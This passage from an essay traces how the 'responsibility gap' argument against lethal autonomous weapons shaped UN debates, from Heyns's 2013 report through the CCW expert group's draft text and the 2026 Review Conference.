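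Heyns does not say that any weapon meets the condition. He writes that legal responsibility "could be" decisive if every candidate for responsibility turned out to be inappropriate or impractical. In paragraph 81 he lists ways to prevent that. States could require someone to accept responsibility in advance before the weapons are used. Heyns cites Arkin for this idea, which resembles the "blank check" that Champagne and Tonkens proposed the same year. States could also install recording devices and review the footage after every lethal use, split responsibility among several people, or amend the rules on command responsibility.

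Recordings would answer Alston's worry about evidence, and the other measures would help where many people share a decision. None of them would satisfy Sparrow in the case he cared about, where the machine makes a decision that no human controls. But Heyns has said that the robots he is discussing are not agents of that kind, so he can consistently treat the responsibility gap as a problem that states might solve.

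Heyns's recommendations were more cautious than those of Human Rights Watch, which had called for a ban. He asked each state to declare a moratorium on testing, producing, transferring and using autonomous weapons until there was an international framework for them. He also asked the UN to convene a panel of experts that would report within a year. He thought the weapons might comply with the law in some circumstances, especially when used alongside human soldiers, and he put the burden of proof on those who wanted to deploy them.

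### The vacuum of moral responsibility

Heyns returns to responsibility in paragraphs 92 to 97, this time as a moral question. He asks whether it might be inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, even if the targets were enemy fighters and the weapons obeyed international humanitarian law and saved lives on average. If it is, no degree of technical competence could justify using the weapons. He sees a possible "vacuum of moral responsibility" in addition to the legal vacuum.

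Heyns's reason is that a human being should take the decision to kill and "internalize (or assume responsibility for)" the cost of each life lost. This is close to Sparrow's appeal to respect for the enemy. Human Rights Watch left that appeal out of its case for accountability in "Losing Humanity" (2012), so Heyns could not have taken this part of Sparrow's argument from that report.

Heyns also borrowed an image from Sparrow. In paragraph 95 he writes that critics have described the use of these weapons as treating people like "vermin" who are "exterminated", and in note 72 he cites page 11 of Sparrow's 2011 chapter. Sparrow had already used both words on page 67 of "Killer Robots", to defend his premise. Heyns instead uses the image as an example of the strong intuitive reactions that such weapons provoke, and adds his own comparison to "mechanized pesticide".

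Sparrow is not Heyns's main source here. Heyns names the philosopher Peter Asaro in the text, for the argument that the law implicitly requires a human decision to use lethal force, but cites Sparrow only in a footnote. He cites Asaro again for the claim that similar reasoning helped bring about the ban on landmines. Sparrow had also discussed mines in "Killer Robots" (pp. 67–68), suggesting that they are wrong partly because nobody takes responsibility for deciding who dies.

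The moral version of the argument is harder to answer with the remedies in paragraph 81, because an official who agrees beforehand to take the blame has still not considered whether a particular person should die. Heyns is firmer here than in his legal discussion. He concludes that machines "lack morality and mortality" and so should not have power over life and death. His historical support for this is weak. He suggests that leaders who had personally taken the central military decisions of the world wars went on to found the UN, and that insisting on human responsibility for killing has helped to prevent another global war. Many other things could explain why there has not been one, including nuclear weapons.

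### The Human Rights Council debate of May 2013

Heyns presented his report to the Human Rights Council in Geneva on 30 May 2013, and governments debated autonomous weapons in an international forum for the first time. *Consensus* (2013), by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, gives the better count of individual states that spoke, 20, and lists the statements for the European Union and the Islamic states separately. The 20 include Sweden, whose delegate spoke about the rapporteur's mandate and a coming report on drones. Wareham reports that two dozen states gave their views, and the British organisation Article 36 also counts 24 in *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*. Wareham's list reaches 24 by counting Pakistan twice, because it also spoke for the Organization of the Islamic Conference, and by including the European Union, Iraq and Uganda. Elsewhere she says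 Uganda did not comment on the weapons, and she transcribes no remarks from Iraq.

Eight of the 20 delegations raised responsibility or accountability in their own statements, according to the transcripts that Wareham published. Sierra Leone asked who would be to blame if robots broke the law, and Brazil mentioned uncertainty about accountability for the killings. Morocco was concerned about malfunctions. Indonesia came closest to Sparrow's reasoning, saying that the robots' autonomous decisions "complicate the issue of responsibility".

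Other delegates spoke about the duties of governments. Switzerland insisted that states may never delegate their responsibility for lethal force, and Iran referred to the legal responsibility of states and subordinates. Mexico wanted accountability for acquiring, developing and transferring weapons as well as for using them. France said its policy rested on the full responsibility of military and political leaders, and that it had no plans to acquire weapons able to fire independently. Pakistan, speaking on behalf of the Islamic states, also raised legal responsibility, and the UN disarmament office asked how accountability could be maintained once humans no longer made the final decision.

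No speaker named Sparrow, and no state argued that the weapons were unethical because nobody could be responsible for them. Only Pakistan supported a ban, but in its national statement it objected to one-sided killing, the effect on developing countries and the lower cost of going to war. The speakers' statements are evidence of a general concern about accountability, which Heyns's report had just raised. Heyns's influence is clearer in the statement of the International Association of Democratic Lawyers, which repeated his phrase "accountability gap or vacuum" and criticised him for going no further than moratoria.

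The campaign had already circulated a version of the argument that was closer to Sparrow's. Its synopsis of 21 May, *Report of the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013), listed the people who might be accountable and noted that Heyns had not settled on any of them. It quoted his sentence about the nature of a weapon and the phrase "vacuum of moral responsibility". The synopsis did not mention Sparrow. It also left out the remedies in paragraph 81 of Heyns's report, which made the gap look harder to close than he had suggested.

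In the Council itself, however, the campaign's speaker, Beatrice Fihn of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), said the central question was whether letting machines decide whom to kill is inherently wrong. She did not mention accountability separately. Five days later, Sparrow published an article in The Conversation, *Lethal autonomous robots must be stopped in their tracks* (2013), which Wareham lists among the press coverage.

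Brazil and France suggested discussing autonomous weapons at the CCW, and later that year states agreed to do so. When Heyns addressed the Council again in June 2014, only nine of 32 speakers mentioned autonomous weapons, according to WILPF's *Discussing Killer Robots at the Human Right Council* (2014). Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, three of the nine, wanted to confine the subject to disarmament forums such as the CCW.

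## What became of the argument in the Geneva weapons talks?

The CCW is a treaty that restricts particular conventional weapons through separate protocols. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any party can block an agreement. They held informal meetings of experts on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a formal group of governmental experts, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts. The group first met in 2017. It can recommend a treaty, but only the parties can decide to negotiate one.

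Several people who knew Sparrow's work spoke at the informal meetings. Heyns addressed delegates in 2014 and 2015. Sharkey and Peter Asaro, both members of the committee that Sparrow co-founded, were among the experts invited in 2014. Human Rights Watch released "Mind the Gap" just before the 2015 session. Delegates could therefore have encountered the argument without reading "Killer Robots". They could also have thought of the general worry themselves, since any lawyer would ask who is liable for a new kind of weapon.

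Diplomats seldom cite philosophers, so a delegation may reason as Sparrow did without naming him. A more useful sign is whether it argued that armies must not use autonomous weapons because no one would be responsible for what they do.

### How states answered

Pakistan came close to this reasoning at the early meetings, where its delegation argued that autonomous weapons would create an accountability vacuum and give their users impunity. It counted this among its reasons for a ban. The word "vacuum" recalls Heyns's report. But "impunity" suggests that someone guilty goes unpunished, whereas Sparrow argues that blaming the officer would be unfair.

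Other states that want new law point out that international humanitarian law places duties on states and people, not on machines. They argue that if a machine takes over a decision that the law assigns to a person, nobody may be answerable for it. In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a treaty to ensure meaningful human control over the selection and attack of targets. Like Sparrow, these states hold that people cannot fairly answer for what they do not control. But they think states can preserve that control by law, while Sparrow expected armies to give it up.

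The United States draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a US working paper for the expert group's first meeting in 2017, argued that the people who decide to use an autonomous weapon remain responsible for that decision because the law of war binds people, not weapons. The United States rejects Sparrow's premise that the machine's choice of target can excuse the officer. In the American view, the weapon makes no choice of that kind, so the officer is in the same position as one who orders an artillery barrage.

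This is a good answer for the weapons that armies are likely to have soon, and Sparrow himself had moved towards it by 2016. It does less to answer the objection about criminal intent in "Mind the Gap", because a general statement that humans remain responsible does not identify anyone a court could convict.

States can also point to their own liability. The expert group's 2022 report, which Digital Watch quotes, affirms that every internationally wrongful act of a state "entails international responsibility of that State", including acts involving autonomous weapons. States that give this answer reject a different premise of Sparrow's, that the responsible party must be an individual. Human Rights Watch conceded in 2015 that the answer is legally sound, but it does not give bereaved relatives the explanation that Sparrow thought they were owed.

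### Papers for delegates

Sparrow's most direct route into the talks was the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps develop international humanitarian law. In August 2017 he was one of the experts at an ICRC round table on the ethics of autonomous weapons. The ICRC drew on that meeting for *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems*, which it submitted to the expert group in April 2018.

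The ICRC's main ethical concerns in the 2018 paper are human dignity, moral responsibility and the loss of human agency in decisions to use force. It concludes that people must keep enough control to preserve a link between what they intend and what the weapon does. Sparrow's argument also depends on such a link, but the ICRC uses it to work out how much control people need, and treats responsibility as one consideration among several.

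Sparrow also wrote about the Martens clause for the ICRC's law and policy blog in November 2017, the month the expert group first met. The clause appears in treaties on the laws of war and says that where no specific rule applies, people remain protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". It suits the argument about respect he published in 2016 better than the argument of "Killer Robots". Public revulsion at robots that kill is some evidence of what the public conscience dictates, but it does not help settle whether an officer controls a machine.

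*Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), a report by two bodies that advise the Dutch government on international affairs and international law, reached a conclusion close to the American one. It found no accountability gap so long as humans keep meaningful control and make the decision to deploy the weapons. This condition implies that a gap could open if armies gave up that control.

### The guiding principles of 2019

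In November 2019 the parties to the CCW endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. Under one, human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons "must be retained since accountability cannot be transferred to machines". States should consider this across the weapon's whole life cycle. Another requires accountability for developing, deploying and using such weapons, including by operating them within a responsible chain of human command and control.

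Sparrow also argued that a machine cannot be held responsible for a killing. He added that it may be unfair to hold the programmer or the officer responsible either, and concluded that armies must not use the weapon. The principle the parties adopted omits the step about the programmer and the officer. It requires a human to be accountable because a machine cannot be, and so sets a condition on the weapon's use rather than prohibiting it.

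Whether this principle solves Sparrow's problem depends on how states carry it out. A state might design and restrict its weapons so that the officer can foresee what they will do and stop them, which would give the officer enough control to deserve the blame. Or it might leave the weapons as they are and write into its regulations that the officer is responsible, which would risk punishing officers unfairly, as Sparrow feared. The principle allows either approach, which helps explain why it was acceptable to states that disagree about a treaty.

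A further principle is that policymakers should not anthropomorphise these technologies. Policy made this way would not start from a case like Sparrow's aircraft, which may have wanted revenge. Nothing suggests that the drafters had Sparrow in mind, and the advice is sensible for existing weapons. But it meant that the parties never had to decide what would follow if a machine really did act for its own reasons.

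### The expert group's draft text

From 2024 to 2026 the group worked on a draft, called the "rolling text", that set out possible elements of an agreement on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Section V of the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) deals with responsibility. Its first paragraph says that states, parties to armed conflict and individuals "remain at all times responsible and accountable" under applicable international law for their decisions about the weapons, because "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines".

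The change from 2019 is small but important. The earlier requirement that states retain human responsibility implied that they could lose it, while the draft's statement that people remain responsible at all times leaves no room for a gap. The draft also names states and parties to a conflict alongside individuals, so it does not meet Sparrow's demand for a responsible individual in every case.

In the draft, people are responsible for their decisions, whereas Sparrow's premise is about responsibility for each death. An officer could be fully responsible for deciding to launch a weapon while nobody is responsible for the weapon selecting and attacking a particular group of people. Himmelreich defends roughly this division.

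Stop Killer Robots (2026) responded to this section on 4 March, during the first of the group's two sessions that year. The campaign welcomed the statement that responsibility cannot pass to machines, but added that meaningful responsibility requires meaningful human control over weapons. This restores the middle step of Sparrow's argument, that responsibility depends on control. If it does, then people are not always responsible, whatever a declaration says, because they are not responsible for weapons they do not control. The campaign used this point to support the draft's requirements, and Human Rights Watch likewise asked states in September to preserve the measures to promote accountability.

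The ICRC gave its view of the next version in the *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which does not cite Sparrow or discuss a responsibility gap. The provision most relevant to his argument, paragraph 32 of the July draft, would ban the use of autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires. Another would require the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Together they would exclude many of the machines that worried Matthias, because an operator who can anticipate a weapon's effects can answer for them. The ICRC justifies both provisions by the existing rule against indiscriminate attacks, so the same weapons could become unlawful without anyone relying on the responsibility gap.

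The ICRC also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the draft lacked. It warned that such weapons might attack wounded, sick or surrendering combatants. The aircraft in Sparrow's example also attacks surrendering soldiers, but he used it to ask whom to charge afterwards, while the ICRC wanted to prevent such attacks.

The draft covers far more weapons than Sparrow's argument does. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of a closing session, the chair explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what it was designed for. It covers a weapon if people specify a class of targets and the system determines which objects in that class to attack. The system need not have anything like beliefs or desires. Sparrow would have compared many such weapons to artillery, and for those the statement that humans remain responsible is plausible.

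Turkey told the same session that it would accept the report only on the understanding that the references to human judgment and control create no legal standard beyond existing law and do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Read this way, the text would do little to prevent a responsibility gap, because a state could affirm human responsibility without giving anyone more control than the law already requires.

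AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the parties reached agreement on 5 September. In another United Nations transcript, the chair of a later meeting said that the group had adopted its final report by consensus, including elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The parties still had to decide whether those elements would become binding.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

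They took up that question at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. According to Farge's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026), around 100 countries wanted binding rules, which the United States, Russia and Israel opposed.

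Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, so much of the conference proceeded informally. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. The quotation in that title is a step in Sparrow's argument, and every party to the CCW had accepted that step in 2019. States in Geneva disagreed about what they should have to do about it.

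*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed during the last night of the talks. Løvold writes for the advocacy group Lex International and favours a treaty, but his account of the final compromise agrees with the news reports. The original proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. At about two in the morning on 21 November, delegates were considering a text to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to negotiating and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, the text had "elaborate" in place of "negotiate" and no longer included the prohibitions and restrictions.

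The parties therefore agreed to draw up an instrument by consensus but left open whether it would be binding. The expert group is to report back in 2028. The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the deal a significant achievement, while ABC News reported that Stop Killer Robots lamented a "watered-down mandate". The most important change for Sparrow's conclusion is that the mandate no longer mentions prohibitions. The parties may still agree on some, but any one of them can veto the result.

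### The General Assembly

Some observers now want to pursue a treaty outside the CCW. The UN General Assembly decides by vote and no single country has a veto, but its resolutions on the subject do not bind states. On 1 December 2025 it adopted resolution 80/57 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to its record, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). The resolution called on the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations. A headline from the Stop Killer Robots campaign, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, appears to refer to a 2026 vote on a successor resolution in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament.

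Support in that committee had stood at 156 states in November 2025. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* quotes the resolution's concerns about an arms race, miscalculation, a lower threshold for conflict, and the spread of the weapons to armed groups. The quoted passage does not mention responsibility for deaths, and is closer to Sparrow's case for arms control in his 2009 magazine article.
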